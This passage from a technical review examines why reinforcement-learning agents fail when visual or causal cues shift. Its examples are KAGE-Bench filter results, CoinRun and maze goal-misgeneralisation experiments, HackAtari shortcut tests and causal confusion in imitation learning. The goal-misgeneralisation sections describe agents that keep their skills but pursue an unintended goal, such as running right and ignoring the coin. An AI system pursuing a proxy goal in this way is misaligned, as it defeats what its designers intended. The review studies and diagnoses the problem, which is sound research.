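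With the default settings the character moves at most one pixel per step, so a run can waste only ten of its 500 steps and still succeed. A policy that loses twelve steps at one obstacle covers 488 pixels, almost 98% of the course, and fails. When a filter removed all colour saturation, average distance fell by 12.6%, from 499 to 436 pixels, while success fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Cherepanov and colleagues say they did not tune the threshold to exaggerate the gaps, but a threshold of 430 pixels could give a very different ranking of the filters.

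Return mostly reflects how well the policy avoids unnecessary jumps and standing still, because one unnecessary jump cancels the reward for 50 pixels of progress and one step without movement cancels the reward for 25. It can still help to diagnose a failure. When the background changed from black to noise, the policy covered 332 fewer pixels and its return fell by about 1,868. If the policy stood still for one step per missing pixel, that would account for about 1,725 of the lost points, so it apparently got stuck.

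By contrast, darkening the edges of the image reduced distance by only 9 pixels but return by 526, which would fit about 48 extra presses of the jump button. This interpretation is less certain because the published distance and return can come from different points in training.

Many of the training averages include failed runs, which can also make the gap in return look small. A success rate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10 over ten runs is consistent with nine perfect runs and one total failure. Training used no filter in any of the nine filter pairs, yet training success ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

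### A policy that ignores the screen

A policy that presses right and jump at every step, whatever the image, completes 59% of episodes. After the visual change, the trained policies' average success rate is below 59% in 25 of the 34 pairs, and at most 22% in 17 of those. Failed training runs explain some of these cases. For example, success was only 60% in training and 55% after the character changed from a skeleton to a clown. But failed training can't explain why success fell from 86% to 1% when a filter shifted every hue by 180 degrees.

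A policy may do worse than a blind one simply because it fails to recognise obstacles, rather than because it follows a misleading cue. The reward penalises jumps, so training favours a policy that jumps only when it recognises an obstacle. If new colours make the obstacle unrecognisable, that policy may not jump and may get stuck, while the blind policy jumps over everything.

The order reverses when the policies are ranked by return. The blind policy scores −5,000, nearly all of it from 500 presses that each lose 10 points. A random policy scores −3,892, and the worst trained policy after a visual change scores −1,979. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success together with return.

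But −5,000 is a poor floor. With the default gravity and jump strength, a jump lasts about 20 steps on level ground if we ignore air resistance, and the game has no double jump. Most of the blind policy's presses come in mid-air, where they lose points without producing a jump. Pressing once every 20 steps would lose about 250 points, so such a policy might earn a higher return than many of the trained policies do after a visual change. A policy trained on blank images with the same reward would be a better floor for both measures.

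### How an irrelevant feature can do harm without being a cue

Using a similar platform game, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how changes in appearance affect a trained network internally. The first part of the network turns each image into 256 numbers, called features, and the second part uses them to choose an action. With the appearance fixed, they recorded the features across many game states and found the directions in which the features varied most. They then held the game state fixed and varied the background, the distractors or the character's appearance.

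The new images moved the features mostly along directions that had dominated in training. For background changes, the ten leading directions accounted for 87.5% of the squared shift in the features' average. But the new feature values had been rare in training, so the second part of the network had little training in choosing actions from them. A policy can fail this way even if it never used the background as a cue for its actions.

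If this explanation is right, training with displaced features should help. Zelezetsky and colleagues added random noise along the leading directions during training, and peak return rose by up to 20%. Adding noise equally in all directions made performance worse. The measured shift is less conclusive, because the training recordings covered many game states while the test recordings held the state fixed, so part of the shift could come from the chosen state rather than the new appearance.

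The method helped less when all the colours were inverted, or when the background, distractors and character changed together. These changes moved the features in directions along which they had hardly varied in training. This might partly explain why simultaneous distractions in the Distracting Control Suite reduced performance more than their separate effects suggested, though nobody has tested the link there.

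### Best checkpoints and hand-picked pairs

For every run, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest value that each measure reached during training, separately for the training view and the test view. They used the maximum because performance under a changed view can peak and then decline, and they wanted to know whether a method could close the gap at all. These are best-case results, and someone who must choose a policy before seeing the new conditions can't know which checkpoint will do best in them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) uses the term "oracle selection" for choosing a checkpoint by its test performance, and recommends that researchers label it as such. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) adds that such maxima are biased upwards and generally not comparable with scores from the end of training.

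The choice of checkpoint can change a score considerably. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, the best checkpoint scored 5.5 percentage points above the average of the last five for one method and 13.6 points above it for another. On the task of closing a dishwasher, one method peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports similar evidence from outside control. Choosing checkpoints without data from the new conditions captured about 53% of the available gain in one setting and 26% in another.

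The published schedule in KAGE-Bench gives about five evaluations per run, each over 128 episodes. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50%, the best of five such scores would average about 55%, so sampling noise adds little to the reported score. Real instability during training could add more. Using each run's best score strengthens the evidence for the worst failures, because even the best checkpoints averaged 1% success with the hue shift, but it weakens the evidence for the near-zero gaps, because a policy that lost performance later in training would still be scored at its peak.

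The choice of pairs is a bigger problem for the ranking of the groups. Cherepanov and colleagues first tried many settings on the PPO baseline, then selected 34 pairs whose effects on it ranged from harmless to severe. Several filters are at the end of their range, including full brightness, no saturation and the largest possible hue shift, and no common scale exists for comparing these with a change from a teal circle to a pink one. The finding that filters do more damage than character appearance therefore depends partly on which strengths were selected, and layout's place in the ranking depends on one pair. Cherepanov and colleagues caution that the order is specific to this benchmark and this kind of baseline.

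Choosing tests because one model fails them can also distort comparisons between methods. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found this with language models. Test sets built around one model's errors lowered that model's score disproportionately, and the ranking of models could depend heavily on which model was used to build the set.

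### Does image augmentation help?

This concern applies to the benchmark's test of augmentation, which used eight of the configurations on which the PPO baseline had done worst. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a version of PPO on images with randomly placed patches of colour, and it did better than the baseline on seven of the eight. The success rate rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven identical shapes and from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 under the hue shift. On the eighth configuration, which changed the platforms from cyan to red, it fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

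The augmented version also reached a training success of 1.00 on all eight configurations, compared with 0.60 to 0.95 for the baseline, so some of its advantage may come from more reliable learning. It still lost at least 66% of its success on each of the six changes to the figures, lights, filters or platforms.

Augmentations that move the image failed. PPO with random cropping and resizing, and three other methods (CURL, DrQ and SVEA), succeeded in only about 1% of episodes even under the training view, although random cropping had helped greatly on the standard control tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these augmentations fail in the platform game because the policy needs exact screen positions to judge its distance from a ledge and time a jump, and because cropping sometimes removes the character from the picture. PPO with coloured patches learned without difficulty, which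 supports this explanation.

None of the 34 pairs changes the camera's perspective, so the benchmark does not test how a policy performs when a robot's camera has moved a few centimetres. Cherepanov and colleagues list perspective changes and a wider range of tasks as future work. They present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not as a stand-in for real-world conditions.

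## What do games with procedurally generated levels reveal about the cue an agent follows?

An agent can train on 100,000 game levels and still follow the wrong cue if every level pairs that cue with the reward. KAGE-Bench can show which change in appearance hurts a policy. To find out which of two useful cues an agent has learned, researchers have to separate the cues and watch where the agent goes. The best-known experiments of this kind use modified Procgen games.

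### Why more levels do not remove a shared correlation

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program builds each level, choosing the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the program generally places objects uniformly at random over the valid locations, but some games add constraints.

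The variety of procedurally generated levels makes memorisation difficult. For comparison, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even with randomly drawn levels, agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

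Training on more levels also makes it less likely that a cue matches the reward by chance. If a cue points the right way in a share p of all the levels that the program can build, the probability that it does so in all n training levels is pⁿ. If p = 0.5, this is below one in a million after 20 levels. But if the program always links the cue to the reward, then p = 1, and pⁿ = 1 for any number of training levels. The test levels have the same link, so the generalisation gap can be zero even if the agent relies completely on the cue.

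### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, and generally ignored the coin on the way.

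Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, when an agent keeps its capabilities under new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward function correctly rewarded only the coin, but the agent could not learn from the training levels that the coin mattered rather than the end of the level.

### Counting the coins an agent hits by accident

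An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins without aiming for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun*, and their agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that switched at random between running right, jumping right, and moving down and right took the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was aiming for the coin.

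With so many levels, chance can hardly explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. But the difference isn't evidence that the agent looks for coins, because the trained agent is also better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, so it gets further and passes more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent with their own method, which uses images from the new levels to form two guesses about what the reward is for, then asks a person to choose between them. This agent turned back for coins it had passed, but it still took the coin in only 71.70% of levels. The useful range in this test is therefore closer to 55–72% than to 0–100%, and a score of 59% is near the bottom.

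The script is an imperfect baseline because it plays worse than the agent. A better one keeps the agent and makes the coin invisible, while still counting how often the agent touches it:

effect of seeing the coin = P(takes coin | visible) − P(takes coin | invisible)

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. It compared the reward agents earned when they could see the coin with the reward they earned when they could not, which holds their running skill constant. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward in both cases.

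Langosco and colleagues used the same kind of baseline but got a slightly different result. Their agents reached the end without getting the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have. The coin may have attracted the agents a little, or a coin in an unfamiliar place may have made them die or get stuck more often, since those episodes don't count as reaching the end.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"?

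Even if an agent ignores the coin, it isn't clear what it follows instead, because the coin, the end wall and the far right of the level were all in the same place during training. Langosco and colleagues separated the end wall from the far right by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that was trying to reach the wall would have stopped there or come back.

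Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the prediction was highest just before the agent reached it. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

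The policy and the critic can disagree because the critic is used only in training, not when the agent acts. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the reward that follows exceeds the critic's prediction. On the training levels, moving right was always a good choice and the wall was always a sign that reward was near, so both rules worked. No training level had any space beyond the wall, so training did not force the rules to agree there. A researcher therefore can't infer the agent's goal from the critic alone.

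### Breaking the correlation in some of the training levels

Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tested. Doing so in more levels helped further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. When training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. Far more than 2% of the training levels had the coin short of the end: two thirds, if the coins were placed in steps of 10%, as the description of the method suggests. These exceptions were always near the end, whereas those of Langosco and colleagues were spread over the whole level. Both approaches worked, so the exceptions need not cover every position that occurs in the test.

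An algorithm can also look for exceptions and show them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by replaying levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that always runs to one corner of a maze has high regret on any level where the cheese it should find is somewhere else, so it trains more on the levels where it fails. In their corner maze, this worked when 1% of levels put the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

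The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version used the highest return the agent had achieved so far on each level as its estimate. The agent rarely did well on the levels that mattered, so the estimate was too low, and the method did worse than random sampling. Replay also can't help if the original training set has no exceptions. A version that could edit levels, and so create exceptions, prevented the failure even then.

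### Cheese in a corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then let the training cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large. This surprised them, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide. Agents may have kept relying on it because heading for the corner and looking for the cheese only when close would still work on every training level. A policy can thus use the relevant feature for the last few steps and a spurious one for the rest of the route.

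### Colour against shape

Another maze tested whether an agent followed colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. In episodes where the agent could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It seemed to rely more on colour than on shape.

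Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the comparison. The software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

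The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends, where the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. An agent on its way to one object still stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

The first experiment used 100 agents trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

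The explanation lies in how a computer stores colours. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can detect the yellow line using the image's red channel, its green channel or both. An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect the red line against a black background. It goes to the yellow gem because that is the only object it can detect, so it would be misleading to say that it prefers colour over shape.

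To test the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colors, and many had no strong preference. Differences in how strongly agents preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The colour channel explains much of an agent's choice between objects, but not all of it. The green line and the yellow gem look equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only that channel and still chooses the line must be responding to something else, perhaps its shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the gem, which also suggests that shape plays some role.

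Only one of the 512 agents trained to find a white line was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A hundred test episodes can measure one agent's preference quite well, but they provide little evidence of what the same training would produce with another seed.

### Keys and chests

In a fourth game, unlike the previous three, the misleading cue did not match the reward perfectly in the original training levels. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, and tested it with twice as many keys as chests.

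Suppose a training level has five keys and ten chests. Every key is worth one reward, and chests are easy to find, so an agent does well if it concentrates on keys. If a level instead has ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Collecting the extra keys delays the reward, which lowers the return because the training objective gives later rewards less weight.

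An agent that only collected keys would have earned no reward, so collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

### A wrong goal or a preferred feature?

Researchers disagree about how to describe these results. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent pursues the wrong goal, and they give a formal test. Let τ be the agent's path through the environment. The policy counts as goal-directed if

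p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the path's probability averaged over many possible goal-seeking agents, and p_dev is its probability averaged over many "devices", which follow fixed rules without a goal. A policy that is goal-directed but earns little reward has misgeneralised its goal.

Langosco and colleagues computed both probabilities in a simple grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 7%. They constructed these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks, so the calculation shows that the definition sorts clear cases sensibly, but not that the CoinRun agent meets it. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that deciding which goals to include and how likely each one is can be hard.

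Shah and colleagues use a weaker standard, by which behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. By this standard, "go to the end of the level" is a goal of the CoinRun agent, but "goal" here describes only what the agent does.

The findings of Ramanauskas and Şimşek support a more modest description of the coloured-object results than goal misgeneralisation, although they use that term themselves. Many of their agents seem to have learned to detect the target through a particular colour channel. Whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, which the training reward left open. Langosco and colleagues express the same reservation about this maze.

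One way to distinguish a goal from a habit is to test whether the agent reaches the same outcome in different ways. The corner maze offers the best evidence of a goal, because the agent finds its way to the corner in mazes it has never seen. The CoinRun evidence is weaker, because an agent with only a habit of pressing "right" would also pass through the wall.

In the keys game, the top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent has already collected, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. This behavior looks more like attraction to anything key-shaped than a plan to gather keys.

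These tests measure cue reliance whichever side of the dispute is right, because an agent that changes course when the cue is moved is relying on the cue. The two descriptions do predict different behaviour in untested situations, such as when an obstacle blocks the usual route to the cue.

### Altered Atari games

Atari games, the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, have no level generator, and an agent meets almost the same situations in every episode. HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting values in their memory while they run.

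In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching its opponent instead of the ball. One HackAtari variation freezes the opponent after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation. The table shows mean scores for some of the variations. The human players learned on the original games, and each human score is an average over at least three players.

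| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway, cars move in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
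| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In Pong, an agent trained on the changed game did very well, so the original agent's loss was avoidable. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents trained on the changed versions also scored zero, so a zero in those games is not evidence that the original agent relied on a shortcut. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, and without the monkeys the agent has to travel further before it earns anything. Removing them makes the game easier for a person who knows the goal, but harder for an algorithm that has to discover the goal from the score.

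The Pong result is consistent with the agent following its opponent's paddle, but the score alone can't prove it. Heat maps of the pixels that influence the agent are also inconclusive because, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, they highlight the ball and both paddles without showing how the agent uses them. A record of whether the agent's paddle lined up with the opponent's frozen paddle would be more direct evidence.

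Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the comparison to six algorithms and 17 games. For 15 of the games, they recruited about 130 people, who practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People did better on the changed version of 13 games and worse on two. IMPALA, generally the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

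When the Pong opponent froze, five of the algorithms scored between −13 and −18, while IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. Different algorithms can thus learn to follow different cues in the same game. However, IMPALA also used a different network from most of the others, so the comparison does not show whether the algorithm or the network caused the difference.

Some pairs of changes are more informative than a single score. In Breakout, recolouring all the blocks red left PPO's score about the same (391 before, 413 after), so block colour was evidently not important to the agent. Recolouring the paddle and ball red reduced the score to 4. This shows that the agent is sensitive to the appearance of objects it has to track, which is a different problem from relying on a spurious cue. In Space Invaders, shifting the shields by three pixels reduced the score of DQN, an older algorithm, from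 4,173 to 475, but PPO's only from 1,406 to 1,158.

Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues argue that if a change makes a game easier for people but lowers an agent's score, the agent must have learned a shortcut. The human results make it unlikely that the changed games are simply harder to play, but the agent could still have failed because the scene was unfamiliar or, as in Kangaroo, because its usual source of points was gone.

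Recolouring hardly affected agents that received a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of raw pixels, but most changes to the gameplay still did. In Pong, these agents can still use the shortcut because the list of positions includes the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. For instance, researchers can now move the ladders in Kangaroo, which was impossible by editing memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games performed worse on most of the changes, including some that made the game simpler. Training is also much faster, with 100 million steps from pixels taking less than an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to train a second agent on each changed game, the comparison that exposed the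 problem with Kangaroo.

Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalisation, because they change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately, and separating simplified versions from harder ones.

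## What happens when a misleading cue is planted in the training data?

A policy will often follow a planted cue even when the correct one is visible, and it can still predict held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Researchers had to guess which cue an agent had learned in the altered Atari games, but in most of the experiments below they chose the cue, so they knew in advance what a policy that follows it would do.

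### The previous action as a cue

De Haan and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its training images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never brakes. If the dashboard is covered in the training images, the network has to learn from the pedestrians ahead. Relying on the light is an example of what is now usually called causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action, here one of its effects, for the cause.

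A controlled experiment gave the imitator the previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the experiment added the previous action to the list of numbers that the policy receives. In three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), the previous action appeared on the screen as a small white digit. The comparison policies had identical networks and demonstrations, but random noise replaced the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari screens had no digit.

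The extra information can make a policy worse. Suppose the expert changes its action once every 20 steps. A policy that copies the digit, which shows the expert's previous action, is right 95% of the time, both in training and on held-out demonstrations. But once the policy is in control, the digit shows the policy's own last action, so a policy that only copies will repeat its first action forever. Trained networks also use the rest of the screen, so they fail less completely.

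All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the cue earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, where the cue was a digit, the policy that saw it made better predictions than the one that didn't.

De Haan and colleagues found the same symptoms in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that also received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Recent positions reveal the previous action and much else, so the result shows that the extra input made driving worse but does not show which part of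 that input the policy relied on.

### Finding the right cue by intervention

Statistics computed from the demonstrations could not identify the true causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard causal discovery method tests whether a variable adds information about the action once the preceding state and action are known. On this test, all three variables fell below 0.03 bits, so the method would classify none of them as a cause. It fails because the preceding state and action completely determine the current state, so the current state adds no information.

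De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to act under every possible choice of inputs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs and G is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and blanks out the rest. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, so MountainCar has eight, but the 30 numbers that summarise a Pong image give over a billion, too many to try. The algorithm instead plays a few episodes with different masks, fits a linear regression of the return on the mask entries, and then favours masks that keep the inputs with high weights. In a second version, an expert says what to do in the situations where the actions chosen under different masks differ most.

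After a few tens of episodes, the first version had recovered most of the lost reward in MountainCar and Hopper. The masks it selected kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In Pong, the first version discarded the numbers that encoded the digit and kept those for the ball and paddles. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

The design supports the causal conclusion that making the previous action visible in training worsens control, and that hiding it again restores much of the lost performance. It does not measure how strongly a given policy follows the digit. To measure that, an experimenter could freeze the game, overwrite the digit and record which action the policy chooses.

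In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither trial episodes with rewards nor expert queries. It relies on the experimenter usually being able to choose the state in which an episode starts, before any earlier action has linked the variables. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm.

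Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. Any imitator makes small errors, which lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. This is called covariate shift, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the whole problem to it. The comparison policies also drifted away from the demonstrations but did much better without the cue, which is evidence that covariate shift isn't the whole explanation. The two explanations are compatible, though, because the previous action is a good guide only while the expert is in control, so the shift is part of the mechanism. According to the same paper, each known instance has needed its own fix or an expensive expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

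### Confounded versions of 27 Atari games

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, drew the previous action on the screens of 27 Atari games. Their method, OREO, first groups image regions that look alike, such as all the regions that show a paddle. During training it blanks out whole groups at random, so that the policy can't depend on any one object. The table shows mean scores over the 27 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player:

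| Method | With the digit | Original games |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| DropBlock (blanks out random patches) | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

Adding the digit lowered behaviour cloning's score by only 9 percentage points on average. Cloning scored lower with the digit in 18 games, higher in eight and the same in one. The eight include Enduro and UpNDown, two of the games in which de Haan and colleagues had found the digit harmful. Park, Seo and colleagues used a different set-up, giving the policy one frame at a time instead of two and taking demonstrations from a different kind of expert.

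OREO outscored cloning by about 32 points with the digit and 33 points without it, so its advantage can't come mainly from ignoring the digit. OREO still scored 9 points lower with the digit than without it. A high score on the confounded games shows that a method imitates well, but measuring the digit's effect requires comparing scores with and without it.

The original games also contain misleading cues. In Pong, a policy trained on ordinary screens did poorly both on those screens and on screens with the score hidden, while a policy trained with the score hidden did well on both. The second policy had never seen a score but still did well on ordinary screens, so an unfamiliar patch of screen was evidently not enough to cause failure. These results are good evidence that the visible score interfered with learning, although hiding the score during testing does not show which action it prompted.

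Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) object in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that an added digit simplifies the problem. They study policies that see several past observations, from which a network can infer the previous action. Their set-up is more realistic, but an experimenter can't erase the cue without also removing useful information about motion.

### Daylight and traffic

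*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a reinforcement learning paper, starts with the example of a car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on factors the car does not observe, the sun and when people travel, but neither causes the other. A policy that has learned to expect light traffic in the dark may fail if a special event fills the roads at night.

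They describe such tasks as state-confounded decision processes. At each step, nature draws a hidden variable c, and c then influences several parts of the next state at once:

c ~ P(c), and sᵢ′ ~ Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | s, a, c) for each part i of the state

Here s is the current state, a is the action and sᵢ′ is part i of the next state. The reward depends only on s and a. The parts of the next state are correlated because they share c, even when none affects another. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over all distributions of c within a chosen distance of the training distribution.

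A small example from their proof shows how this differs from ordinary robustness. An agent earns 1 point on its first step, when it chooses 0 or 1, and another point on each of the next 100 steps if its choice matches a hidden variable, c. In training, c is always 0, so always choosing 0 earns 101 points. If c becomes 1 in three quarters of episodes, the same policy earns 26 points on average, while tossing a coin earns 51. A conventional robust method, which guards against disturbances of equal size around every state, still always chooses 0. The better policy hedges against the hidden variable, but the example has no visible cue to ignore, so evidence about cues has to come from the experiments.

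Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The policies receive lists of numbers instead of images. Scores are relative to what plain SAC, the actor-critic algorithm used in the Distracting Control Suite, earns under training conditions, where it scores 1.00 on every task:

| Task | In training | At the test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy by day, empty at night | Swapped | 0.56 | 0.99 |
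| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Swapped | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | Swapped | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Direction of a dirt streak matches the side a cube is on | Swapped | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | Near door has a low handle, far door a high one | Swapped | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Behavior | Other car always accelerates | Always slows down | 0.13 | 1.02 |
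| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | Cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |

RSC-SAC, their own method, takes a recorded state and replaces one number with the value from another state that differs greatly in that number but little in the others. A learned model then predicts what would happen next, and the policy trains on the result. This breaks up pairings between values in the training data without anyone having to specify the misleading cue.

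The tasks support different conclusions. In Lift, both colours and both sides of the table occur in training, so only the combination is new at the test, and colour has no bearing on how to lift a cube. SAC's drop in performance shows that it is sensitive to the combination of colour and position. A record of whether the arm reached towards the side that the colour indicated in training would show whether SAC relies on the cue. In Stack, both positions matter to the task, and the robot never had to carry a cube across the table in training, so it may score low because it never learned that movement. Behavior has no such planted pairing, because the other car always accelerated in training, so its test is closer to a change in the rules of traffic.

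Training with random noise did not protect against the swaps. On Lift, a version of SAC trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.92 under training conditions but 0.31 in the test, where plain SAC scored 0.58. Robustness to small disturbances therefore does not show whether a policy can cope with a broken correlation.

### Datasets that don't overlap

In large robot datasets, correlations like these can arise without anyone planting them. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pools over a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets, which tend to have their own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of its about 182,000 tasks appear in more than one dataset. They told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different dataset.

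They measure the risk of such a shortcut by the normalised mutual information between a relevant feature u, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant one v, such as the viewpoint:

2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H(u), the entropy of u, is the number of bits needed to specify u, and I(u, v) is how many fewer are needed once v is known. The ratio is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no positions or viewpoints, and with position and viewpoint independent within each dataset, the ratio is 4 / (D + 4), where D is the sum of the position and viewpoint entropies of both datasets. With one position and one viewpoint per dataset, D = 0 and the ratio is 1. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints per dataset, D = 8 and the ratio is one third.

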